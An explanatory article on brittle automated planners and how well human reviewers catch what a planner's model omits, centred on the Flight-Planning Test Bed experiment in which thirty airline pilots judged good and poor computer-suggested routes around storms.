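# Brittle automated planners and whether human reviewers notice what the planner's model leaves out

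## Planners, their models, and the person who approves the plan

An automated planner is a computer program that searches for a sequence of actions that meets stated goals and constraints. The most familiar example is the route-finder in a car. Airlines use planners to choose flight paths, and engineers use them to lay out the wiring of computer chips. In many of these settings a person must approve the plan before anyone acts on it, an arrangement engineers call a human in the loop. Designers count on that person to notice when the plan does not fit the situation. Since the early 1990s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have run experiments to find out how often people notice.

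A planner works from a model, which is the set of facts, constraints and scoring rules that its designers supplied. A route-finder's model is roughly a list of junctions, the roads that join them, and the minutes each road takes. Given a start and a destination, the program adds up the minutes along different routes and returns the one with the smallest total. Anything the model omits has no effect on the search.

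Suppose a van driver has to get from a depot to a hospital across a river. The planner's model contains two routes, one over a bridge (12 minutes) and one by the ring road (19 minutes). The planner chooses the bridge, which is correct according to the model. But the council closed the bridge this morning. The driver reaches the barrier after 6 minutes, spends another 6 driving back, and then takes the ring road, so the trip takes 31 minutes. The search worked correctly, but the model didn't include the closure, so a faster computer would have chosen the same route.

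The closure is an unmodeled constraint, meaning a real limit, risk or preference that bears on the plan but is missing from the planner's model. Some unmodeled constraints don't block the route. The bridge might be open but icy, or the driver might be carrying something fragile and prefer to avoid the cobbles on the far side.

A planner with model M returns the plan *p* with the lowest cost *c*<sub>M</sub>(*p*) among the plans that satisfy the constraints in M. The driver wants the plan with the lowest cost *c*<sub>W</sub>(*p*) in the real world, W, among those that satisfy the constraints in W. Most differences between M and W are harmless because they don't change which plan is best. For example, a model can safely omit the color of the houses along the route. Omissions are harmful when they make some plans look better than they are compared with others, and searching for the best plan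 tends to select those plans. If a model leaves out a cost that falls only on certain routes, it underestimates the cost of those routes, so a planner that minimizes estimated cost will return them more often than a random choice would.

A brittle system works well in anticipated situations but tends to give poor answers outside them, without warning. The lack of warning matters to the person reviewing the plan because a bad plan can look the same as a good one. For example, a driver's navigation app shows a route over a closed bridge as a colored line with an arrival time, just as it would if the bridge were open.

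### Where brittleness comes from

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, tested airline pilots and dispatchers on flight planning. They also listed four ways a decision-support system can become brittle. The route-finder can illustrate each one.

- **Unanticipated situations.** The designers could not foresee every scenario. Nobody on the team imagined a bridge closing in the middle of the day, so the model has no place to record a closure.
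- **Deliberate simplification.** The designers knew that bridges close, but used an oversimplified model anyway because of cost, time or the limits of the technology. Perhaps the council publishes its closures only on paper.
- **Failure to foresee how the system will behave.** The designers included closures, and made each one expire after a day unless a passing driver reported it again. That seemed a sensible way to clear out stale reports. But nobody drives past a bridge that has been shut for a week, so no new report arrives and the bridge reopens on the map.
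- **Faulty implementation.** The design was sound and the programmers made a mistake. The code reads 4 March as 3 April, and the closure takes effect a month late.

These differ in how much anyone could do for the reviewer in advance. A designer who simplified the model on purpose can give the reviewer a list of what it leaves out, but one who never thought of bridge closures can't list them. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding the misread date. The expiring closure is harder to find because its separate parts pass every test and the problem appears only in a particular kind of week. Better engineering can therefore shrink the problem considerably, but not eliminate it, and the usual plan is to rely on a person to catch the rest.

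### The case for a human in the loop

Smith and colleagues call the person who approves the plan the typical "safety valve", someone who applies their own expertise in making the final decision. A serious argument for this arrangement rests on the fact that experts know a great deal that nobody has written down.

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a review of research on accidents and computerized work, gives reasons to doubt that designers could simply write down what a planner's model leaves out. Instructions of any kind leave gaps, which people fill using what they know about the world and the purpose of the task. Even if someone could in principle identify every ambiguity, removing them all would usually take too much work. The elaborate wording needed for rare cases would also get in the way of the common ones.

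They also describe a nuclear power plant, studied by Hirschhorn, whose managers required workers to follow written procedures exactly. The procedures turned out to be incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so workers developed a "covert work system", which one of them described as doing what the boss wanted and not what he said. The plant got its work done because workers quietly departed from the official model of the job.

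More recently, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, the report of a workshop where engineers reviewed past failures of internet platforms, described those platforms as complex and prone to brittle failure. It estimated that many would stop working within days, and most within weeks, without continuous effort from engineers.

A reviewer can also lower the probability that a poor plan is approved. If one plan in ten is poor and the reviewer catches eight out of ten poor plans, only two plans in a hundred are both poor and approved. The reviewer need not be better at planning than the machine, as long as the reviewer knows different things. The van driver cannot compare thousands of routes, but may well have heard about the bridge on the radio. In *Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 article on the design of decision aids, Woods described person and machine as having partial and overlapping expertise,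 and said the two together could outperform either one alone.

This is a good argument, but it depends on several assumptions that expertise alone doesn't guarantee. The reviewer must have the relevant knowledge, think of it while looking at the plan, and be free to act on it. The figure of eight in ten must also hold for the plans that go wrong, including those that go wrong for reasons the reviewer has never encountered.

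### Doubts from the 1980s

The best-known early challenge is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers often see the human operator as unreliable and try to automate the job away, but leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary set of tasks, with little thought given to how anyone is supposed to do them.

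One task left to the operator is taking over when the automatic system fails, and automation erodes the skill this requires. How well people recall knowledge depends on how often they use it, and they develop practical knowledge of a process only through use and feedback. An experienced operator may therefore lose that skill after years of watching a machine. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but someone who has to step in suddenly starts without that knowledge.

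A second task left to the operator is monitoring. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Giving the job to someone with less training does not solve it either. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

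Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, taking more factors into account and working faster, and then asks a person to confirm that the decisions are right. The person cannot repeat the computation in real time, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. And if the company bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear which decision to accept when the person and the computer disagree.

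Her paper is a short argument from earlier studies and reports no new experiment. The half-hour limit on vigilance seems the least relevant part for a person who approves plans, because they review a particular plan at a particular moment rather than watching a dial all night. The loss of skill applies directly, because a dispatcher who no longer builds routes will gradually lose the knowledge that makes their approval useful.

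Bainbridge's impossible task applies only partly to brittle planners. She had in mind a person checking whether the computer was following its rules correctly. With a brittle planner, it matters more whether the rules fit the current situation, and a reviewer may need only a single fact to answer that. The driver can know that the bridge is shut without redoing the planner's search. Bainbridge also acknowledged that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Her argument does rule out relying on a reviewer to certify that a plan is the best available. The reviewer's remaining, more modest job is to spot what the model lacks, and whether people can do that has to be tested by experiment.

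Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) provided some of the first evidence in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*. They studied technicians who used an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists, to find faults in equipment. The program produced diagnoses rather than routes, but it put the technician in much the same position as a planner puts its user. As Woods and colleagues later described it, the expert system controlled the problem-solving, and the technician in effect observed and acted on its behalf. The program prompted the technician for data and worked toward a solution on the premise that it could solve the problem alone if the data were correct.

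This arrangement proved "very brittle in the face of complicating factors". These could include a novel situation, special local conditions, a slip in carrying out an instruction, or a bug in the program. In each case, someone had to notice that the session had gone off course and bring it back. The question-and-answer dialogue did not help the technician do this. The technicians did any diagnosing in parallel, outside their interaction with the machine.

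On this account, recovering from the program's errors depended on the technician keeping up their own diagnosis. A technician who only answered the program's questions had nothing to compare its conclusion with. Woods and colleagues do not say how many technicians recovered, or how they compared with those who did not. Their account is therefore good evidence of how this kind of teamwork breaks down, but not of how often it does.

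People who notice that a plan is poor can still fail to produce a better one. Woods and colleagues also summarize studies of nuclear plant operators, who had two kinds of problems when they used paper instructions in emergencies. Some kept following the instructions by rote after circumstances had changed. Others correctly saw that the standard response would not work but adapted it badly, for instance by missing a side effect.

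The technicians were also in what Woods and colleagues call a responsibility-authority double bind. They answered for the outcome, but the machine had effectively taken control of the decision, even though its output was called "advice". In hindsight, they would be wrong if they had rejected advice that proved correct or followed advice that proved mistaken. Woods had warned in 1985 that people in this bind may fall into the habit of rejecting whatever the machine produces, or of never overriding it because the penalty for a mistaken override is too high.

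A reviewer may get little help in understanding a plan, as in an example that Woods quotes from chip design. A layout program places the components and connects all but five of the wires, which the engineer is supposed to finish. The engineer doesn't know why the program put the components where it did, and so has to rethink the entire problem from the beginning. Reviewers are strongly tempted to accept a plan when rejecting it means starting over.

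### Measuring a reviewer

Woods wrote in the same article that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. Finding out requires measuring both the catch rate and false rejections. The catch rate is the share of people shown a poor machine-generated plan who reject or repair it. A false rejection occurs when someone overrides a machine-generated plan that was the better choice.

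Reviewers are there to stop poor plans, but the catch rate alone is not enough to judge them by, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 drivers each receive one route from the planner, and 10 of the routes are poor and 90 are sound. The table shows what happens under each of four habits if all the drivers share it.

| Drivers' habit | Poor routes rejected (of 10) | Sound routes rejected (of 90) | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Correct decisions (of 100) |
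|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every route | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90 |
| Reject every route | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 45 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Check the route against what they know | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% | 89 |

The drivers who reject every route have a perfect catch rate, but they also reject the 90 good routes. Nobody can tell from their decisions which 10 were bad, so these drivers are useless as reviewers and the company gets no benefit from the planner.

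The last column can also mislead. Drivers who accept everything make 90 correct decisions, one more than drivers who check. Counting correct decisions favors accepting everything whenever poor plans are rare, because it gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, which they seldom deserve. If a needless detour does one unit of harm and sending a van to a closed bridge does 20, then accepting everything does 200 units of harm, rejecting everything does 90, and checking does 49 (two missed closures at 20 each, plus nine detours).

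Woods suggested analyzing reviewers with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell a signal from noise. It separates two things that the catch rate runs together. Sensitivity is the ability to tell poor plans from sound ones. The response criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before rejecting a plan, given what each kind of mistake would cost. The standard measure of sensitivity is

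*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the drivers who check, *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. For the coin-tossers it is zero, and it would still be zero if their coin were weighted to reject nine routes in ten.

Suppose the depot manager tells the drivers who check to be more suspicious. If their sensitivity stays the same and only their criterion moves, they can raise their catch rate from 80% to 95%, but their false rejection rate will rise from 10% to about 32%. An experiment that used only poor plans would measure the rise in catches but not the rise in false rejections, so the drivers might appear to have become better reviewers.

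This distinction bears on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, such as following the route past a "bridge closed" sign, and errors of omission, such as never looking for the sign because the screen shows no alert. Reviewers of plans have particular reason to worry about omission, because a planner will not alert them to a constraint missing from its model.

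Expertise does not seem to be a reliable protection. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found both types of error when decision aids are imperfect. It also examined complacency, a related failure to monitor automation while busy with other tasks, which appeared in experts as well as novices and was not overcome by simple practice. This is a problem for the safety-valve argument, which relies mainly on expertise.

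Automation bias could lower the catch rate by changing a person's criterion or their sensitivity. The person might see the same evidence but demand more of it before overruling the machine, which is a change of criterion. Or they might stop looking for evidence, which reduces sensitivity. These problems need different remedies. A warning not to trust the screen can shift a driver's criterion, but it also leads to more needless trips around the ring road. To catch the closed bridge without those extra trips, the driver has to find out whether the bridge is open.

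## The flight-planning test bed and its three designs

Testing whether people notice what a planner's model leaves out requires a planner with a known omission and reviewers who know enough to spot it. Philip Smith, Charles Layton and Elaine McCoy, who later wrote the paper listing the four causes of brittleness, built such a planner at Ohio State University between about 1989 and 1992 with NASA support. They called it the Flight-Planning Test Bed and tried it out on airline pilots.

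### Changing a route in the air

An airliner takes off with a flight plan that sets its route, altitudes and speeds. The route follows standard airways, called jet routes, through a series of navigational fixes, or named points on the map. Crews rarely follow the plan exactly, because storms develop differently from the forecast, other traffic keeps the plane below its intended altitude, or a passenger falls ill. En-route flight planning means changing the plan after takeoff. The crew share this job with air traffic controllers and with dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground.

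In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues list many factors that can affect the new plan, including the plane's weight (which falls as it burns fuel), the winds, runway lengths, passengers' connections and the paths of nearby planes. The list also includes both the best guess and the uncertainty of each weather forecast. Some rules allow exceptions. Over the United States, 33,000 feet was an altitude for eastbound flights only, but a controller might let a westbound plane use it if nothing was coming the other way.

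*Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*, by Smith, Layton and McCoy, reports that the team watched five airline crews work in a flight simulator before designing the test bed. A design paper attached to Smith and McCoy's 1991 progress report, *Enroute Flight Planning*, describes some of what the crews did. About an hour into the simulated flight, one crew saw storms ahead and asked to go north of them. More than an hour later they were facing storms anyway. "I'm not wild about going between those things," one crew member said, because the storms were less than 20 miles apart, and the crew decided to go around. Another crew picked Toledo after Detroit closed and stuck with it, although the weather there was doubtful and their fuel was falling. They never asked whether they would have enough fuel to go elsewhere if the weather at Toledo turned bad too.

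The crews often described a change roughly and left the details to somebody else, with requests such as "Can you find us a route north of this storm?" The test bed imitates this by letting pilots describe roughly what they want while the computer works out the rest. The team also moved away from existing flight-planning software that asked users to weight fuel, lateness and other factors. Smith and McCoy thought pilots did not reason that way and would find it easier to set limits, such as the most turbulence they would accept.

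The designers ruled out full automation because they did not trust the available methods to replace human judgment, but they were not sure that keeping a person involved would be enough. Smith, Layton and McCoy (1990) asked in *Enroute Flight Planning*, a final report to NASA on the first phase of the work, whether a pilot who understood how the program worked would still "detect situations where the computer is operating outside of its intended scope". The test-bed experiment was partly an attempt to answer that question.

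### The two screens

The version that pilots used ran on a Macintosh with two color monitors. The left one showed a map of the continental United States with the plane's position and up to four candidate routes. Pilots could add fronts, cloud, radar images of storms, winds and the network of jet routes, and could zoom in on any area. They could view either the current weather or the forecast for an hour ahead. The forecast view also showed where the plane would be by then on each route, so pilots could compare its position with the storms'.

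The right monitor showed a flight log, a kind of spreadsheet with a column for each leg of the route. Each column gave the leg's altitude, speed, arrival time and remaining fuel, and a single word for its worst turbulence. Clicking on the word brought up the pilot reports it was based on. The team modeled fuel consumption and speeds on a Boeing 757 to avoid confusing pilots with unfamiliar figures.

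The bottom of this screen compared the candidate routes by arrival time, time in the air, remaining fuel and distance. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) gives an example in which the shortest route covers 1,534 nautical miles and leaves 13,054 pounds of fuel, while the longest covers 1,817 nautical miles and leaves 7,353 pounds. These measures are useful, but none reflects the chance that a route will become unusable, so a pilot who wanted to judge that had to go back to the map.

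### Three versions of the system

The team built three versions of the test bed. All three gave pilots the same screens and weather data but differed in who proposed a new route and when.

With the sketching-only version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one fix after another. The program accepted a leg only if a jet route joined the two fixes, although a real controller can often send a plane directly from one to the other. The computer then worked out the altitudes and speeds that would burn the least fuel in the prevailing winds, and filled in the flight log. It didn't propose any routes.

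The second version kept the sketching tool and added a route finder. The pilot chose a destination and maximum levels of turbulence and precipitation, then clicked a button. The program either returned a route within those limits or reported that there wasn't one. The pilot could then accept the route, change the limits and search again, or sketch another route. Until the pilot did one of these things, the map showed only the original route.

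The third version had both tools and also ran the route finder automatically when it detected a problem with the original route. The search kept the original destination and allowed no turbulence or precipitation. The pilot started with two routes on the map, the original and the computer's alternative. This is an early recommendation, a machine suggestion shown before the person has examined the problem.

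Only the third version guaranteed that every pilot would see the computer's plan, so it measures the catch rate most directly. Pilots using the second version might never ask for a route, or might set limits that produced a different one. The sketching-only version has no catch rate because pilots have no computer plan to reject, but it is needed as a baseline because some pilots may choose a poor route on their own.

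### What the route finder optimized

The published accounts differ on what the route finder minimized. Smith and McCoy wrote in December 1991 that it minimized fuel consumption. Layton and colleagues describe it as finding the shortest route within the pilot's limits, and the undated NASA report on the same experiment also specifies the shortest distance. These are different goals, because a short route into a strong headwind can burn more fuel than a longer one with a tailwind.

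The program probably didn't change between the two accounts, because 27 of the 30 pilots had already taken part by December 1991. More likely, the calculation had two stages, which would make both descriptions partly right. The route finder would have chosen the shortest path that met the limits, and the optimizer already used for sketched routes would then have set the altitudes and speeds along that path to save fuel.

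Neither goal accounted for uncertainty in the forecast, and the route finder had no way to represent it. If the forecast showed clear air at some point on the map, the route finder treated that point as clear, however close it was to a growing storm.

Of the four causes of brittleness, leaving out forecast uncertainty was a case of deliberate simplification. The designers had listed it as part of the problem, and Smith and McCoy gave it as an example of something a designer may not know how to build into a program. The designers could therefore have warned the pilots about it, but Layton and colleagues don't mention whether the training included a warning.

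### A gap between two storms

An invented example shows how much this omission can matter. Suppose a plane has two ways past a pair of thunderstorms. The route through the gap between them is 1,000 miles long, and the route around both is 1,060. The forecast shows the gap staying open. If it closes before the plane gets there, the crew will have to turn back and go around, flying 1,300 miles in all.

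Both routes avoid the forecast storms, so the route finder picks the shorter one, through the gap. But if the gap has a probability *p* of closing, the average length of that route is

1,000 × (1 − *p*) + 1,300 × *p* = 1,000 + 300*p* miles.

The route around the storms is 1,060 miles whatever happens. The two are equal when 300*p* = 60, which means that *p* is 20%.

| Chance that the gap closes | Average miles through the gap | Miles around the storms | Shorter on average |
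|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,060 | Gap |
| 10% | 1,030 | 1,060 | Gap |
| 20% | 1,060 | 1,060 | Equal |
| 30% | 1,090 | 1,060 | Around |
| 50% | 1,150 | 1,060 | Around |

A planner that treats the forecast as fact always uses the first row. With a 30% chance of closure, it estimates the gap route at 1,000 miles, when the true average is 1,090. Its estimate for the other route is correct, so it wrongly chooses the gap route.

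Distance also understates the harm of a late diversion. The extra flying uses fuel that would have kept other airports within reach, and the crew may already be close to the storms when they turn back. If a pilot considers those risks as bad as another 300 miles of flying, a closure counts as 600 miles instead of 300, and the break-even point falls to 10%. In general, the longer route is better when the chance of closure is greater than that route's extra distance divided by the harm of a closure in miles.

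Setting stricter limits doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. A pilot who allows no precipitation will still get the route through the gap, because the forecast shows no precipitation there. If the forecast shows light turbulence on the way around the storms, a pilot who allows no turbulence rules out that safer route and is left with only the gap.

Searching for the shortest route adds to the danger because the shortest path around an obstacle usually runs right along its edge. The jet routes would sometimes force a plane to keep farther away, but nothing else in the program left room for an error in the forecast.

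Requiring the planner to keep a minimum distance from storms is a partial remedy that needs no probabilities. If the planner has to stay at least 20 miles from any storm, it can't use a gap that is 30 miles wide. Smith and McCoy included a minimum distance among the limits that a pilot might set, but the version used in the experiment offered only turbulence, precipitation and destination. A fixed distance would sometimes send planes on needless detours around storms that were dying out.

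To turn down the gap route, a pilot only has to realize that the gap might close and judge whether the chance is closer to one in twenty or one in three. The crew in the simulator did something like this when they decided not to fly between two storms. But they had found the problem themselves, and no computer had suggested the route.

### How the experiment worked

The team paid thirty male pilots from eight major airlines to take part. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience, with a range of 1,200 to 28,000. The team randomly assigned ten pilots to each of the three versions. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the groups is more likely to come from the system's design than from the pilots' skill. But with groups this small, one pilot's choice changes a group's result by ten percentage points.

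Each session lasted three hours. Layton and colleagues say training took about half of that, while the 1991 progress report gives roughly two hours, during which each pilot practiced on two tasks until proficient. The pilot then worked through four cases. In each, an experimenter described a flight that had just run into bad weather and asked the pilot to decide what the aircraft should do. The team also ran the experiment with airline dispatchers.

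In the automatic version, the experimenter added that the computer had suggested an alternative "based on constraints of no turbulence and no precipitation", and told pilots, "You may accept either of these plans or develop your own." The experimenter did not say that the computer had treated the forecast as certain, so a pilot could easily have taken "no turbulence" to describe the route, when it described only the forecast.

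The pilots thought aloud as they worked. The team videotaped them, and the computer recorded every action and its time. These records make it possible to tell whether a pilot who accepted a route had compared it with others or barely looked at it. Smith and McCoy reported that the team chose the categories for analyzing this material before collecting any data, which made it harder to fit the analysis to the results.

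After the last case, the team asked each pilot to evaluate the full range of possible routes, including any the pilot hadn't explored. This shows whether pilots who accepted a poor route would still defend it after considering the alternatives, so the label "poor" doesn't depend entirely on the experimenters' opinion.

Every pilot did the four cases in the same order, and the one with the poor suggestion came third. By then, pilots using the automatic version had already seen two reasonable suggestions. This is fairly realistic, since people usually use a planner on routine days before they see it fail. But it means the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a suggestion early from the effect of having seen good ones before. The pilots also worked alone, whereas in a real flight a first officer, a controller or a dispatcher might object to a bad route.

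### What the designers expected

Layton and colleagues expected pilots who had to sketch their own routes to work out more alternatives in detail, but to have trouble finding the routes that saved the most time and fuel, because there were so many ways around most of the storms. They predicted that pilots who received an automatic suggestion would explore fewer alternatives and think less about the uncertainty of the forecast, and would therefore accept the computer's route without evaluating it properly.

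The third case tested this second prediction. The team based it on real weather data and chose it because the automatic suggestion was poor, for the same reason as in the storm-gap example. They wanted to know whether pilots would be "drawn into the computer's 'world'" and fail to use what they knew about forecasts.

Layton and colleagues had not realized that the same prediction applied to the first case, where the computer's route was reasonable but ran fairly close to a storm. Many of the pilots who sketched their own routes chose to stay farther away. The researchers admitted that they had not thought enough about how uncertainty in the weather would affect those pilots. They wrote that, as designers, they had unintentionally behaved like the pilots who used the automatic version.

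## What thirty pilots did with good and poor route suggestions

In the first of the four cases, each pilot was five minutes into a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, with a solid line of thunderstorms ahead. The storms reached 37,000 feet and the plane could climb only to 33,000. The forecast showed the one gap in the line closing. All thirty pilots went around the northern end, which was more direct than the original route, but they differed in how much room they left. Of the ten pilots who could ask the computer for a route, nine took the one it found, and so did nine of the ten who received that route automatically. Only two of the ten who had to sketch their own routes chose it, while six stayed farther north of the storm.

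Layton and colleagues trace this difference to one decision over South Dakota. At a fix near the town of Dupree, a pilot going north of the storm could start turning toward Chicago by way of Sioux Falls or carry on to Redwood Falls in Minnesota. Pilots using the sketching tool had to specify the next fix, so they had to zoom in on this part of the map. Close up, they could see that the leg to Sioux Falls ran near the forecast storm, and some began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One wondered aloud about the storm moving farther north and checked how much farther north he could go.

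Most pilots with the route finder never faced that decision. Eighteen of the twenty looked at the finished route on the national map, often without displaying the jet routes, and concluded that it looked all right. One, identified as C3, said, "That looks like about what I would have in mind." Another, A9, compared the suggested route with the original on time, fuel, wind and passenger comfort, and said, "I really can't see any better way I could plan it right now." He had thought about going south of the storm, but he didn't ask whether the northern route should pass farther from it.

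On this account, the sketchers were more cautious because their tool made them do a chore, not because anyone had told them to worry about the forecast. The chore also led two sketchers to leave the original route at the second possible turning point instead of the first, which used more fuel.

The researchers considered all of these northern routes reasonable. They had not foreseen the sketchers' caution, and they concluded that designers should not rely only on general predictions about how people will use a system. They recommended that designers also work through many specific scenarios, setting out what a user might look at and think at each step, and then test the system on real users to find what the designers missed.

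In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, met another line of storms, which pilots could plausibly pass at either end. The two detours were almost the same length, but the northern one had tailwinds and the southern one had headwinds. The southern detour could look shorter because the storm at that end looked smaller. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north, as did nine of the ten who could ask for a route. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer.

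Three of the sketchers never opened the wind map, so they didn't know about the headwinds. But seven of the ten pilots in the on-request group didn't open it either, and nearly all of that group still went the better way, because the computer had chosen it for them. There may have been no good reason for its choice. If the program minimized distance, as Layton and colleagues write, it was choosing between two detours of nearly equal length without taking the wind into account. Pilots who accepted the northern route without looking at the wind got a good result, but if the program had chosen the southern route, they would have had no way to tell that it was worse.

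### The poor suggestion

In the third case, the plane had left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, two minutes earlier. Storms were scattered over a large area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and one of the tallest was directly on the planned route. The forecast showed the storms moving north and slightly east and merging. A pilot could go east or west, but both ways had problems.

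The eastern route ran between two large, severe storms near Wichita Falls, Texas, and very close to the forecast position of an intense storm. Summer storms in Texas are known to be volatile, and the two could have grown together before the plane arrived. The western route avoided the gap between them but had some turbulence. The computer returned the eastern route when a pilot allowed no turbulence and no precipitation, and the western route when he allowed light turbulence and light precipitation. The automatic version always used the stricter limits, so it always suggested the eastern route.

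| Version of the test bed | Chose the eastern route | Chose another route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 | 9 |
| Route finder on request | 3 | 7 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 | 6 |

Every pilot in the automatic group saw the poor suggestion, and 60% caught it. One sketcher in ten chose the same route unprompted, so the two groups differed by three pilots.

An unknown number of the seven on-request pilots who chose another route never saw the poor one, so the group's 70% does not show how often pilots caught a poor suggestion. C3 and C8 both count among the seven, but only C8 turned down a poor suggestion. C3 allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, as he had in the first two cases. The computer suggested the western route, and he took it after comparing it only with the original. C8 allowed no turbulence or precipitation, and the computer suggested the poor eastern route. He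 checked it for turbulence, studied the weather, sketched two western routes of his own, and chose one of those, saying he might have to change it as the storms developed.

Sketching kept most pilots out of the gap, but it didn't reliably lead them to a good route. Two sketchers each made six attempts before choosing a route. Another went around the eastern side of the whole storm system, which used 24% more fuel than the western route. A fourth looked into flying over the storms, then tried several ways around them, and chose a route much farther west than the computer's western one. He noticed that it burned extra fuel, but also that he could land at Albuquerque, El Paso or Dallas if he had to. He was planning for the possibility that his first plan would fail, which the route finder could not do.

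All thirty pilots looked at the radar map of the storms in this case, including the eight who chose to fly between two storms, so a failure to check the map can't explain their choice.

### How pilots ended up in the gap

Several pilots in the automatic group went through the same steps before choosing the poor route. They noted the computer's suggestion, then produced a western route, either by sketching it or by changing the limits and searching again. They rejected the western route because the turbulence display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over its last third. They saw no other plausible option, so they took the computer's route.

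Layton and colleagues identify two errors here. The first resembles what the psychologist Amos Tversky called elimination by aspects, in which a person discards an option for failing one criterion without weighing its other merits. This saves effort when there are many options, but the outcome can depend on which criterion comes first. A pilot who starts with turbulence discards the western route, while one who starts with distance from severe storms discards the eastern one. In the second error, pilots accepted the eastern route by default and showed no sign of considering how uncertain the weather around it was.

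A9 was one of them. He dropped the route because of moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet, although the plane could climb to 33,000. C8 had also found turbulence on his own western route, but he tried to fix the problem by raising the altitude of one leg.

Turbulence was also a poor criterion for comparing these routes. The computer had found the eastern route by searching for one with no forecast turbulence, so no other route could look better on the turbulence display. More generally, if a reviewer checks a plan using only the measures the planner optimized, the plan will nearly always look better than the alternatives, whether or not it is good. To find the fault in the eastern route, a pilot had to use knowledge the planner lacked, such as what Texas storms can do in an hour.

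One sketcher chose the eastern route without a suggestion. He had zoomed in on the area around Denver and was deciding one leg at a time. From Pueblo, Colorado, he could head for Tucumcari in New Mexico or Amarillo in Texas, and he picked Amarillo because it was farther from a storm. From Amarillo he considered three fixes and picked Wichita Falls, which took him into the gap. Each choice made some sense at the time, but he never compared the whole eastern route with a western one.

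He was also using the wrong map. He probably chose to go east because of storms south of Pueblo, but those storms were on the forecast for an hour ahead. His plane had just taken off and would pass Pueblo well before then, and the map of current weather showed no storms there. Other pilots made the same mistake, apparently without realizing which of the two maps they had open.

In the first case, planning leg by leg made pilots more careful near Dupree because the dangerous part of the route was right in front of them when they chose the next fix. But in the third case, it drew this sketcher's attention to a minor problem near the start of the flight and away from the serious one farther on. Making people build a plan in small steps seems to help only when the important risk is visible from one of those steps.

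When the team questioned the pilots afterward, both this sketcher and A9 said they preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues mention only these two changes of mind, so we can't tell how common they were. But both pilots could recognize the better route when someone asked them to compare the whole range of routes. They already had the knowledge that a human in the loop is supposed to contribute, but they didn't use it when they made the decision.

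### A case without a right answer

In the last case, a plane flying from Albuquerque to New Orleans faced a single storm near Dallas that was moving slowly northeast. The most efficient detour was to the north, but it broke pilots' standard rule of thumb to pass a thunderstorm on its upwind side. The southern detour burned 368 pounds more fuel, or about 2%, and took 3 minutes longer. Pilots could also fly over the storm, whose top was at 28,000 feet, but they would meet turbulence and the storm might grow.

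| Version of the test bed | North | South | Over the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Route finder on request | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Automatic suggestion | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The computer suggested going north, and slightly more pilots in the automatic group did so, but the difference was too small for the researchers to conclude much from it. They thought the version of the test bed might have mattered less here because there were far fewer sensible routes. A sketcher could find the efficient route without help, and any pilot could easily think of the main alternative to the computer's suggestion.

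C8's reasoning shows how close the decision was. He got the northern route from the computer, sketched a southern one, and said it didn't matter which he chose. Then he thought of flying over the storm, so he relaxed his limits and searched again, but the computer still suggested going north. This led him to consider how uncertain the forecast was and what he would have to give up to avoid that uncertainty altogether, and he went south. He used the same route finder that had made it easy for others to ignore the forecast's uncertainty, so the tool didn't prevent pilots from considering it.

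Competent pilots could easily disagree about which route to take. The southern route was worth its extra 368 pounds of fuel only if the chance of trouble in the north was high enough, and two pilots could judge that chance differently. Even pilots who agreed about the storm could differ in how much risk they would accept.

Layton and colleagues could not tell whether the pilots differed in their weather expectations, their training, or how they weighed safety against fuel. They say there is no objective way to decide who was right. For the same reason, the three pilots in the automatic group who turned down the northern route had neither caught a poor plan nor wrongly rejected a good one. A planner's model leaves out some preferences of the person who has to carry out the plan, and that person is the authority on them.

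### Is "overreliance" an explanation?

Layton and colleagues call labels such as "overreliance" on the computer too shallow to explain the pilots' behavior in the third case or to guide a designer. In their view, a design's effects depend on how its features interact with a particular scenario, so an explanation has to follow the pilot's reasoning through that scenario.

Part of their evidence is the number of pilots in each group of ten who worked out more than one kind of route in detail, such as one north of a storm and one south of it.

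| Case | Sketching only | Route finder on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

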